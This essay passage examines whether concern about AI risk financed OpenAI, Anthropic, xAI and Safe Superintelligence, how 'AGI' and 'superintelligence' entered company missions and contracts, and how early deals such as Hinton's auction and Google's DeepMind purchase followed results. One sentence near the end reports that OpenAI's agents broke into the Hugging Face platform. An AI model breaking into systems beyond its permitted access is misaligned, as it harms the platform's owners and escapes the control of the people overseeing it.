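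The founders also consulted people who worried about safety. Some months before the launch, Altman held a dinner in Menlo Park for Musk, Brockman and Sutskever. Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Chris Olah, who also attended, became well known for their work on AI safety, and all three later worked at OpenAI.

### Early support

Several safety organisations publicly welcomed OpenAI. Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published the announcement on launch day, though six days later it ran the Slate Star Codex critique. Nate Soares, who had succeeded Luke Muehlhauser as head of MIRI, had been talking to Altman and Brockman as they assembled their team. In MIRI's *OpenAI and other news* (2015), he said he was excited to see OpenAI join the field and optimistic that it would produce promising alignment research as well as more powerful systems.

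In 2021 Soares struck out that sentence and added a correction. He remembered feeling "some cautious optimism plus a bunch of pessimism" in 2015, but had expressed only the optimism. He had also expected OpenAI to work mainly on making AI more powerful. Readers of his original post would have taken it as an endorsement from the organisation that had worried about AI the longest. He was probably being polite to people he hoped to influence, and others may have done the same, so public praise from that time is poor evidence of what safety researchers thought.

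The most valuable endorsement came in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and the foundation offered general support instead, although it knew that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing the state of the art. The foundation expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, in which Karnofsky would visit about once a week, encourage alignment research, and help oversee safety and governance.

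Open Philanthropy reasoned that advanced AI might arrive within 20 years, and that if it did, the laboratories that built it would have far more influence than groups that only studied the risks. OpenAI and DeepMind seemed the most likely to build it, so the foundation thought a voice inside one of them would be very valuable. It had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, but by 2017 it knew of no clear disagreements. The foundation also had close personal ties to OpenAI, though these don't make its reasoning wrong. It disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Christiano, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

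In a second essay, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) suspected that OpenAI had little need for Open Philanthropy's money. OpenAI gained approval instead, because the largest funder of AI safety had now treated it as a safety project. By Hoffman's count, the grant was bigger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

In a later forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a participant who had reviewed the correspondence and talked to Karnofsky recalled Altman's attitude as relaxed, more an invitation to join in than a plea for money. This participant thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round a little before 2019, or its first donors would have given more. Another participant was less sure, and compared research to drawing balls from an urn, at $1 million a draw, with a 1%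 chance each time of a result impressive enough to attract a huge investment. Thirty extra draws would give a laboratory with no other money a 26% chance of such a result, but would add much less for one that could already afford hundreds.

OpenAI had a billion dollars in announced commitments, but Musk, its main donor, gave about $38 million in all, only slightly more than Open Philanthropy, a foundation worried about AI risk. Open Philanthropy's grant came too late to have created OpenAI, but it paid for a large share of OpenAI's early work.

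## Did concern about risk finance Anthropic and later laboratories?

In 2021 Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela, its former vice-president of safety and policy, started a rival laboratory, Anthropic. At least nine other OpenAI employees joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Dario had been one of the advisers relied on by Open Philanthropy, the foundation that gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, partly for a say in how it handled safety.

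The founders said they wanted to put safety first. A critical forum post, *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, describes a bitter dispute between them and OpenAI's executives. The founders also had an ordinary reason to start a company, since they had led the training of GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI released in 2020, and few other people knew how to train such a model.

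### Why build the models themselves?

The founders gave their reasons in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). In 2019 several of them had worked out "scaling laws", which predict how much a model improves as its developers use more data and computing power. In 2023 the founders expected the computing power used to train the largest models to grow about 1,000-fold over the next five years. GPT-3 had used about 250 times as much as its predecessor and was dramatically better. They concluded that there was a more than 10% chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade, and that nobody knew how to make such a system reliably safe.

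These beliefs alone did not require starting a laboratory, but the founders also believed that safety researchers need the most capable models. The worst problems might appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see how those methods hold up as models grow. If large models are very dangerous, experiments on them are probably the only way to prove it. Renting access to another company's model would not be enough, because some of this work requires changing the model or looking inside it.

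The founders admitted that such research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. They said they generally did not publish work that made AI more capable, and that they had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. ChatGPT did not come out until months later, so they gave up a real commercial advantage by waiting. They also promised to warn others if alignment proved impossible.

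In *Anthropic*, Matuschak finds the argument unpersuasive because it leaves out incentives. The company, its employees and its funders would all have strong reasons to go faster, and the founders did not explain how they would resist that pressure. They also said little about how other laboratories would react, which was Hoffman's main worry about OpenAI.

A later Anthropic text, quoted by the forum user kouteiheika, relies more openly on the race argument. It calls the company's strategy a bet that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", safety-focused laboratories should be at the frontier. The argument, like the one in Altman's 2015 email to Musk, depends on the assumption that powerful AI will be built anyway.

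### The money

Anthropic (2021) announced its first investment round on 28 May 2021. Jaan Tallinn, who had earlier owned about 1% of DeepMind, led the round and invested $25 million, according to Salon. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy; the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a foundation; and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who is better known for urging America to stay ahead of China.

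Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led Anthropic's second funding round in 2022. The round totaled $580 million, according to EA Forum, and FTX supplied $500 million of it. Anthropic named two of his colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, among the other investors. Bankman-Fried was then a prominent member of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and treats AI as a leading danger. FTX went bankrupt that November, and a jury later convicted him of defrauding its customers.

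After that, most of the money was commercial. The table shows some of the main investments. The figures for 2026 come from Anthropic (2026). Those for the 2025 round and the latest valuation come from *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

| Date | Amount | Lead investor or buyers | Value of company |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | $124 million | Jaan Tallinn | |
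| 2022 | $580 million | Sam Bankman-Fried | |
| By 2024 | $4 billion | Amazon | |
| March 2025 | $3.5 billion | Lightspeed Venture Partners | $61.5 billion |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | Private investors | $965 billion |
| November 2026 | $91.6 billion | The public, through a stock market listing | About $1.1 trillion |
| November 2026 | $26 billion | Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other companies | |

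ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) gives a higher valuation of $1.5 trillion, perhaps because that figure includes shares that employees have yet to receive.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the prospectus, reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before the listing. The November sales bring the total to about $258.6 billion. The first two rounds raised $704 million, or 0.27% of that total. This overstates the share from people known for worrying about AI, because it includes money from Schmidt and others. Tallinn's $25 million and FTX's $500 million together make up 0.20%. The true share is probably between 0.20% and 0.27%, unless worried investors also bought a lot of shares later.

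But in mid-2022 the same $704 million was nearly all the money Anthropic had raised. It almost certainly paid for the first version of Claude, and it funded the company until Google and Amazon became interested.

### Would the founders have found the money anyway?

Tallinn thinks concern about risk helped finance Anthropic. In a forum discussion he said that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that without him Anthropic would probably have started with venture capital, perhaps at a better price. He thinks the founders chose investors like him because they wanted to limit the profit motive's influence on their early strategy.

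Tallinn has an interest in believing this, since it means his money didn't speed anything up, but the circumstances support him. Money for AGI was much easier to find in 2021 than it had been for DeepMind in 2010. Microsoft had already invested in OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders could point to GPT-3 as their own work. One of Tallinn's critics in the discussion conceded that the founders could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars from venture capitalists. Without investors worried about AI risk, Anthropic would probably have started within months of when it did, though it might have had to sell products sooner.

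The investors' approval may have mattered more than their money. Tallinn concedes that pointing to investors who shared the founders' concerns could have helped with early recruiting, though he isn't sure it did. The critical forum post says that leading figures in AI safety recommended Anthropic to engineers, and Salon cites a New York Times report that many early employees were effective altruists. An engineer who would have refused to join an ordinary start-up racing toward AGI might have joined one that Tallinn and Moskovitz had backed. If so, the advocates helped Anthropic recruit scarce talent, which a venture capital firm would have found harder to replace than their money.

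The early investors got little formal power. FTX's shares carried no votes, and Moskovitz could attend board meetings but not vote. As Anthropic went public in November 2026, he said that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that the company and its rivals should slow down. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces the statement from the New York Times. The couple had moved their stake to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit from selling it.

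### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Musk also gave safety as a reason for founding xAI in 2023. He said that an AI built to seek the truth would be unlikely to wipe out humanity, because people are an interesting part of the universe. This is a strange argument, since scientists often harm the things they find interesting. Salon points out that he announced the company only four months after signing the open letter calling for a six-month moratorium. He had registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March, about two weeks before the date on the letter.

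Musk had feared AI long before he started xAI, but in 2023 he had other reasons to want a laboratory. ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous, and he had fallen out with its leaders. He was also rich enough to start a company without help from anyone worried about risk. By the spring of 2024 xAI had raised $6 billion. Concern about risk seems to have given Musk a justification for founding xAI, and perhaps part of his motive, but it doesn't seem to have brought in much of the money.

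Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after joining the board's failed attempt to remove Altman. In June he started Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said the company would have one product, a safe superintelligence, and that its business model would protect it from short-term commercial pressure. They also planned to improve their systems' abilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. That would be hard to do, because other companies had found that work on one goal takes people and computers away from the other.

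Within three months they had raised $1 billion. One of the investors was Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder Marc Andreessen had dismissed the idea that AI would kill everyone. So investors did not need to fear AI to finance a laboratory with "safe" in its name, as long as a famous researcher ran it. This somewhat supports Tallinn's view that Anthropic could have found other backers, though by 2024 investors had seen ChatGPT and were much keener to fund AI than in 2021.

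### Torres's charge

In a 2024 Salon article, the philosopher Émile Torres accused the people who warn about AI of having launched and sustained the race themselves. Torres links Tallinn's investment in Anthropic to Yudkowsky, whose blog posts convinced Tallinn of the danger. Torres thinks the race argument persuaded these people partly because they think highly of their own intelligence. Torres compares them to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then demands to be captain, and thinks that without them "there probably wouldn't be an AGI race right now at all".

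Torres is right about most of the connections, and Anthropic's is among the closest. But they do not show that there would have been no race without people who were worried about risk. Google and Facebook were already investing heavily in AI, and the team behind GPT-3 could probably have raised money from people who had never read Yudkowsky. To support that claim, Torres would need to show that the technical advances depended on people who were worried about risk.

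A footnote to *Core views* provides some evidence for this. Anthropic wrote there that scaling laws had justified the cost of training GPT-3, but that the team also wanted AIs that could read and write because these would make it easier to experiment with systems that engage with human values. If the founders remembered their motives correctly, concern about safety had already contributed to one of the most important advances in AI before Anthropic existed. Other researchers would probably have trained a model like GPT-3 anyway, but perhaps a year or two later.

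### Tallinn's explanation

Tallinn says his policy is to invest in AI companies and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that the companies would raise the money anyway, that he can give away more if he is richer, and that safety groups will need his donations most if AI advances quickly. The third point makes AI shares a kind of insurance, because they rise in value in the situation he fears.

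Tallinn has also acknowledged problems with investing in Anthropic. Its shares were hard to sell until it went public, so if AI had advanced very quickly he might not have got his money out in time to spend it. He also thinks critics have a fair point if they judge the investment as a policy for everyone in his position. One worried investor's refusal may change nothing, but if all of them had refused and had told engineers to stay away, Anthropic might have struggled to recruit. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who had long worried about AI, turned down a chance to invest, partly because he did not want to signal approval or become biased in the company's favour. Tallinn discussed the same concern with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares before investing, and says he still can't see that refusing would have made the world obviously better.

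In December 2026 Tallinn told the BBC that he expected "extinction in the next few years" if people did not keep AI under control. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* that Tallinn called for a halt to training but would let people keep using current models. He had earlier complained to Semafor of a "dissonance" between executives' private concern about AI and their public reluctance to act on it. His experience suggests that choosing founders who share an investor's fears gives the investor little influence over what those founders do later.

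### What have safety-minded laboratories achieved?

Defenders of Anthropic say it has improved research, industry norms and government policy in ways that an ordinary competitor would not. The evidence is probably best for research. Even the mathematician Olle Häggström, a harsh critic of the company, cites its studies when he argues that AI systems are beginning to understand their own situation and might therefore hide their intentions. Outsiders could have done some of this work, but not the parts that require full access to a frontier model.

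In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy promising to develop more powerful models only if it could meet matching safety standards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within about eight months. The timing suggests that Anthropic influenced them, but the British government was also pressing companies for safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park. All of these policies were voluntary, and each company could rewrite its own.

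The effect on government policy is harder to judge. Amodei's warnings probably carry extra weight because he runs a frontier laboratory. Häggström praises him for speaking so openly about the risks, but objects that Amodei treats pressing ahead as the only option and does not ask whether the public consents. Häggström suspects that ambition and a desire for glory, more than money, have biased Amodei's reasoning.

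Anthropic's founders also tried to protect its mission through its legal structure. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must weigh the long-term benefit of humanity against shareholders' profits, and a trust whose members have no financial stake will choose most of the board. A company owned by the seven founders controls 50.1% of shareholder votes on other matters. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks designed more for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

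The founders have also pledged 80% of their shares to philanthropy. Their combined holdings were worth about $142 billion after the listing, so the pledge comes to about $114 billion, more than 160 times what Anthropic raised in its first two rounds. If much of that went to AI safety, it could far exceed all the field's spending so far. But the pledge is not legally binding, and the founders can give the money to other causes.

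Many outsiders are unconvinced that Anthropic deserves its reputation for safety. On the day its shares began trading, *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Nobel and Turing prize winners had signed a statement calling the company unsafe. Beff Jezos, who campaigns for faster AI development, had also signed it, so the signatories almost certainly wanted different things from Anthropic.

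The prospectus gives critics a more specific reason for doubt. In 2023 the founders warned that using AI to do AI research could make the transition to powerful AI especially fast, and said they might prefer the transition to take centuries. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that automating this research is now the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

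## How did "AGI" and "superintelligence" enter company missions and fundraising?

In 2025 Meta and Microsoft each set up a team with "superintelligence" in its name, and OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. People who were eager to build such machines used both words before any large company did, and they deserve most of the credit for the term "AGI". If the companies nonetheless took their vocabulary from risk advocates, the warnings may have helped set the industry's goals.

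### Where the words came from

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he expected such a machine to design better ones. He called it "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Although Good saw the danger, he opened his paper by claiming that humanity's survival depended on building one early. In the 1990s he suspected that he should have written "extinction" instead of "survival".

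By 1998, Bostrom was using "superintelligence" to mean an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". His paper that year was mostly about computing power and how soon such an intellect might arrive. He discussed the dangers in a 2003 paper on ethics, but he also saw a case for hurrying, because a friendly superintelligence could protect people from other new technologies. Many executives didn't come to know the word as part of a warning until his 2014 book.

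The term "AGI" has two separate origins. Mark Gubrud, a Maryland researcher, used "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, quoted on Stack Exchange. The article discussed the risks of new technology, so the term first appeared in something close to a warning, but few people noticed it.

Some years later the AI researcher Ben Goertzel needed a title for a book he was editing. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it but preferred it to the alternatives, and he learned of Gubrud's article only afterwards. Goertzel and Legg both wanted to build a system with general intelligence, and they needed a name to distinguish it from the single-purpose programs most AI researchers were writing.

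### DeepMind

Legg later co-founded DeepMind, and his term "AGI" became part of its pitch. The Journal of Petroleum Technology's *DeepMind and Google*, the opening of a magazine profile, describes Hassabis's talk at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in August 2010. He began to tell the audience what he wanted to build, stalled, and then said "AGI". A founder could still be nervous about using the term, but by using it Hassabis also showed the audience that he shared their ambition.

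One of those people was Thiel, who evidently did not think of AGI mainly as a danger. *DeepMind and Google* reports that he told the 2009 summit his biggest fear was that the Singularity, the point at which machines overtake people and progress becomes explosive, would take too long to arrive. This worried him more than a robot uprising did, and he thought the world needed new technology to escape economic decline. He said this about a year before he invested in DeepMind, so it is better evidence of his motives than anything he has said since.

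Google DeepMind still uses the term "AGI" to describe its work. It says that AI, "and ultimately" AGI, could drive one of the greatest transformations in history, and that its staff are building AI "safely and responsibly". These statements do not mention human extinction, which Legg had once warned about.

### OpenAI's mission

OpenAI's founders described their goal more boldly in private than in public. In June 2015, Altman told Musk that the laboratory would try to build "the first general AI". In the launch announcement that December, OpenAI (2015) said its goal was to advance "digital intelligence". The announcement also discussed "human-level AI", but it didn't use the terms "AGI" or "superintelligence". The founders wanted to hire leading machine-learning researchers, many of whom still found talk of AGI embarrassing.

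The text on OpenAI's website is also missing the word "safely". The day after the launch, MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted OpenAI's belief that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Conn's copy has the same wording, but the sentence on OpenAI's website now ends "as possible". The edit may only have been meant to tidy an awkward phrase, but it removed the only limit that sentence placed on spreading AI widely.

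AGI became OpenAI's official goal in April 2018, when the company published its Charter. The Charter is a little over 400 words long and uses "AGI" 12 times, but never "superintelligence." Its definition of AGI differs from Gubrud's.

| | Gubrud, 1997 | OpenAI, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of system | Can "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge" | "highly autonomous" |
| Compared with people | Must "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" | Must "outperform humans" |
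| At what | "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" | "most economically valuable work" |

Gubrud had already defined AGI partly by what the machine could be used for. OpenAI dropped his comparison with the brain and his reference to war, and made paid work the whole standard. This has some advantages, since economists can measure work more easily than intelligence, and losing their jobs is what many people fear most from AI. The definition also describes an enormous market. Workers earn roughly half of a world output of more than $100 trillion a year, so an investor can see how much a substitute for most of them might be worth.

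In its Charter, OpenAI also warned that the late stages of AGI development could become a race that left no time for safety. If a careful project that shared its values came close to AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The promise resembles Armstrong and colleagues' suggestion that teams merge. But OpenAI also made the argument for racing part of the same mission, writing that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because advocacy alone would not be enough.

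OpenAI chose its words to suit its audience. In written testimony to a House subcommittee on 18 April 2018, its strategy and communications director, Jack Clark, introduced OpenAI as a company working to ensure that "powerful artificial intelligence benefits all of humanity" (Clark, 2018), which is the Charter's mission without the term "AGI". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defined AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", a definition that does not mention work.

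### The clause in the Microsoft contract

A vague definition of AGI can cause more trouble in a contract than in a mission statement. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license only its "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. Willison (2026) collected the successive versions of this clause in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

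| Agreement | Test for AGI | What AGI would change |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | No public test beyond the Charter's definition | Microsoft would lose its commercial rights |
| 2023 | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit, the most the earliest investors could receive | The same |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent panel of experts verifies it | Microsoft would lose its share of revenue and its rights to research methods, but keep its rights to models and products until 2032 |
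| April 2026 | None | Nothing |

The original clause made sense only if AGI was unlike any other product, because a company does not normally tell its biggest investor that its rights will end when the product works. OpenAI was founded out of fear that AGI might dominate the world, and its founders presumably wanted Microsoft's money without giving Microsoft control of such a technology. The clause is one of the few places where an idea the advocates had spread could have cost an investor a great deal of money.

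The 2023 test removed much of that cost, because Microsoft could lose its rights only once OpenAI was able to earn enough to pay its early investors everything they were due. That threshold was $100 billion, so a set of profitable office assistants might have counted as AGI, and a system smarter than all of humanity would not have counted unless it could make that much.

Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft (2025) obtained rights to models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", and became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. In February 2026 the companies said that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been reached were unchanged. Two months later OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would run until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and did not mention AGI. Willison concluded from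 that phrase that the AGI clause no longer applied, and Directions on Microsoft (2026) agreed. Both were interpreting a press release rather than the contract, but because the payments and the licence have fixed dates, a declaration of AGI would change little.

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper by Müller and Spielkamp for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that talk of superintelligence is convenient for AI companies because it doesn't threaten anyone's profits. The paper reasons that profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. This criticism of the industry fits the history fairly well. The 2019 clause was an exception, since a controllable AGI would have cost Microsoft dearly, but Microsoft and OpenAI weakened the clause as AI grew more capable and then apparently removed it. They also had an ordinary commercial reason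 to do so, because neither could plan around a contract that might change once some experts agreed on a definition.

### Superintelligence as a brand

Companies could raise money on the idea without using either word. In the spring of 2023 TechCrunch published parts of an Anthropic presentation to investors. Anthropic planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available, and thought such models might start to automate large parts of the economy. It predicted that the companies that trained the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Such a lead is close to what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage. Anthropic had published its views on the dangers of advanced AI only a month or so earlier, but here it presented the lead to investors as a reason to buy shares.

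"Superintelligence" became fashionable about a year later. In June 2024, the month that Ilya Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence, Masayoshi Son told shareholders of the Japanese investment company SoftBank that artificial superintelligence would be 10,000 times as clever as people and would arrive within ten years. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, called AGI only a starting point and superintelligence the final goal. He also said Alibaba would spend more than the 380 billion yuan already planned for AI infrastructure. Alibaba's shares jumped that day, but investors were reacting to the spending and a partnership with Nvidia as well as to the talk of superintelligence.

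Mark Zuckerberg, who had criticised talk of doomsday in 2017, adopted the word "superintelligence" in the summer of 2025. He reorganised Meta's AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs and promised "personal superintelligence", which would help each user pursue their own goals. He acknowledged that it would raise new safety concerns, but the product he described sounded more like a very good assistant than a machine that might take over the world. Meta was behind and recruiting hard, and it probably wanted a more ambitious term than AGI, which was by then a common goal among the leading laboratories.

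Microsoft announced its own superintelligence team in November 2025, nine days after a new agreement with OpenAI allowed it to pursue AGI alone. Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind founder who had pressed Google for an ethics board, led the team. He rejected the idea of a race to AGI and called his goal "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that works in people's service and stays within limits. The word "humanist" implies that superintelligence might not serve people if its builders were careless. But by June 2026, Microsoft was free to compete directly with OpenAI and was building its own frontier models, as Sweezy (2026) noted in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*.

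None of this is good evidence that Bostrom's warning brought these companies into AI. Meta and Alibaba had invested in AI for a decade or more, and all of the companies had seen what ChatGPT did for OpenAI. Without his book, they could have used a different word and spent about as much.

### Going off "AGI"

While other companies were adopting "superintelligence", some of the people who had done most to publicise AGI were tiring of the term. Dario Amodei wrote in 2024 that it was imprecise and loaded with hype, and that he preferred "powerful AI". In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". Later that month, after posts by OpenAI staff started a rumour that the company already had AGI, he told his followers to cut their expectations "100x". *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations* (Nolan, 2025) reported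 both statements. In August, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5 to a mixed reception, Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term". His criticism was fair, since OpenAI itself had at least three definitions of AGI. He also had reason to be careful with the term because declaring AGI still had consequences under the Microsoft contract.

OpenAI's official language changed in April 2026, the day before it announced the new Microsoft terms. Altman's *Our principles* (2026) is more than twice as long as the Charter but uses "AGI" only twice and "superintelligence" once. Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* listed the reduced emphasis on AGI first, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) summarized the changes as less about AGI and more about power.

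Altman did not repeat the promise to stop competing with a careful project that was about to succeed, and this omission matters more than the count. He wrote instead that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He used "superintelligence" only once, to warn that a handful of companies might control it. He thus kept the part of the old warning about dictatorship, which OpenAI's founders had feared in 2015. He also mentioned alignment and catastrophic harm, but as two concerns among many.

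A falling count does not show that Altman had stopped believing in AGI. Three months later he said in a podcast interview that "we are now, like, in the singularity". *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that, for the first time in more than a decade, he was thinking about what would come after superintelligence, and that he expected it to be "hugely positive". Musk also used the word "singularity" that week, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. A month earlier Hassabis, who had stumbled over "AGI" at the Singularity Summit sixteen years before, told an audience at Stanford's business school that people would one day look back on the present as the "foothills of the singularity". Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reports that he also worried about a race to the bottom among the laboratories.

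### What counts of words can show

The available counts of how often companies talk about AI mostly track the term "AI" itself, which covers a bank's customer-service software as well as superintelligence. Estrada (2025), in *Earnings calls citing 'AI' surge in 2025 as 'uncertainty' mentions fade*, reported that the term was appearing on more and more calls between large American companies and their investors. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) studied such calls and found that about 95% of sentences connecting AI with productivity were about future gains. Investors were evidently hearing a lot of promises about AI, but these may have had little to do with AGI.

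The research company AlphaSense searched transcripts of earnings calls and investor conferences for "AI" and "bubble" within five words of each other. Briefly's *Talk of an 'AI bubble' is exploding on earnings calls* reports that the search found nine transcripts in 2023, 24 in 2024, and 42 in the last three months of 2025 alone. Many of these mentions came from analysts asking whether there was a bubble and from executives denying it. A similar count for "superintelligence" would also mix believers with sceptics.

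Even if we could count only sincere enthusiasm for AI, that would not show that expressing it brings in money. The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026) found that all of the growth in investment by listed American companies came from the largest ones that were positive about AI. Their optimism may have led them to spend, but a company that has already decided to build data centres has good reason to sound optimistic about them.

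### The prospectuses

A prospectus is a better guide than a slogan because investors can sue a company that misleads them. When SpaceX, which owns Musk's xAI, filed to sell shares in May 2026, it told investors that AI was a $26.5 trillion market. AI made up 93% of the total market SpaceX hoped to serve, and most of that AI market was software for businesses, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). Musk had once invested in DeepMind to monitor the danger of AI, but his company was now estimating the market for something very like the "economically valuable work" in the Charter.

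Anthropic took almost the opposite approach in the prospectus it filed that October. It gives its legal purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit, without using "AGI" or "superintelligence". But it warns buyers that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Meta had put "superintelligence" in a laboratory's name and said much less about the danger. The claim that AI will be immensely powerful has survived every change of vocabulary since 2010, but whether people also said that nobody knows how to control it has depended much more on who was speaking.

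Anthropic's section on risks is also very long. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put it at 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's filing. But the length is little indication of how much the section covers extinction. Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, used 50,400 words, and lawyers have good reason to list as many risks as they can, because shareholders find it harder to sue over a loss they were warned about. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thought Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger to sound like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objected that the filing included little about the risks to people other than investors. Securities law explains much of that, since the purpose of a prospectus is to tell people who buy shares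 how they might lose money.

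## Did working systems move more money than arguments did?

The main alternative to the idea that warnings fed the AI boom is that investors followed results. On this account, researchers built systems that did surprising things, large companies saw a chance to make money or a competitor to fear, and the warnings made little difference. The dates of the biggest deals mostly support this. But Microsoft's internal emails, which came out in court, show that one deal often credited to ChatGPT was under way before ChatGPT's release.

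### AlexNet and the auction

In the autumn of 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor in Toronto, and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever published a nine-page paper on a program that recognised everyday objects in photographs more accurately than any earlier program. The program, now called AlexNet, was a neural network, a mathematical system that learns from examples and is loosely modelled on brain cells. Most researchers had given up on the method. Metz (2021) recounts in *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy* that those who still used it often left the words "neural network" out of their papers to avoid annoying other scientists.

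Within days Kai Yu, a researcher at Baidu, wrote to Hinton, and Baidu offered $12 million for a few years' work by the three of them. Hinton asked if he could hear other offers first. He set up a company with three employees and no products. That December, about two months after the paper, he auctioned it by email from a casino hotel room at Lake Tahoe. Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind bid, but DeepMind could offer only its own shares and soon dropped out. Hinton stopped the auction while the bids were still climbing and sold to Google for $44 million, or nearly $15 million per person.

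Nobody in Metz's account bid out of fear of superintelligence. Hinton wanted financial security for a neurodivergent child, according to ABS News Service's *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. Yu had already believed in neural networks for years, but the paper gave him something to show his superiors. He thought the auction did more to convince them, because they saw how much their American rivals would pay.

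### Why Google bought DeepMind

DeepMind's Atari program received roughly what a human player gets: the picture on the screen, the controls and the score. The same program taught itself to play many different games, some at a superhuman level. Larry Page saw a demonstration and "wanted in", according to ABS News Service. Google bought the company in January 2014 for more than $500 million, Efrati (2014) reported at the time in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*.

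Two months later, Page explained the purchase on stage in Page (2014), *Where's Google going next?*. He began with search. Google wanted computers to understand people better, and speech recognition was poor, so it had taken up machine learning. It then ran the same methods on YouTube videos, and the software discovered cats without anyone telling it what a cat was. DeepMind's game-playing program excited him because "it's one program that can do a lot of different things", and he imagined applying that sort of intelligence to people's schedules. He did not mention danger when he explained the deal, but he also left out Facebook's rival bid, so his list of reasons was incomplete.

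AlexNet seems likelier than DeepMind's Atari results to have started the bidding for researchers like DeepMind's, though Atari probably helped to settle the price. According to ABS News Service, Google and Facebook were already trying to buy DeepMind by the end of 2012, the year before it published those results. Page may have seen an early version of the game player, but Hinton's auction had just shown how much a few researchers could fetch. The auction also alarmed Hassabis, who had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent and now decided that he had to sell.

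### What Microsoft turned down

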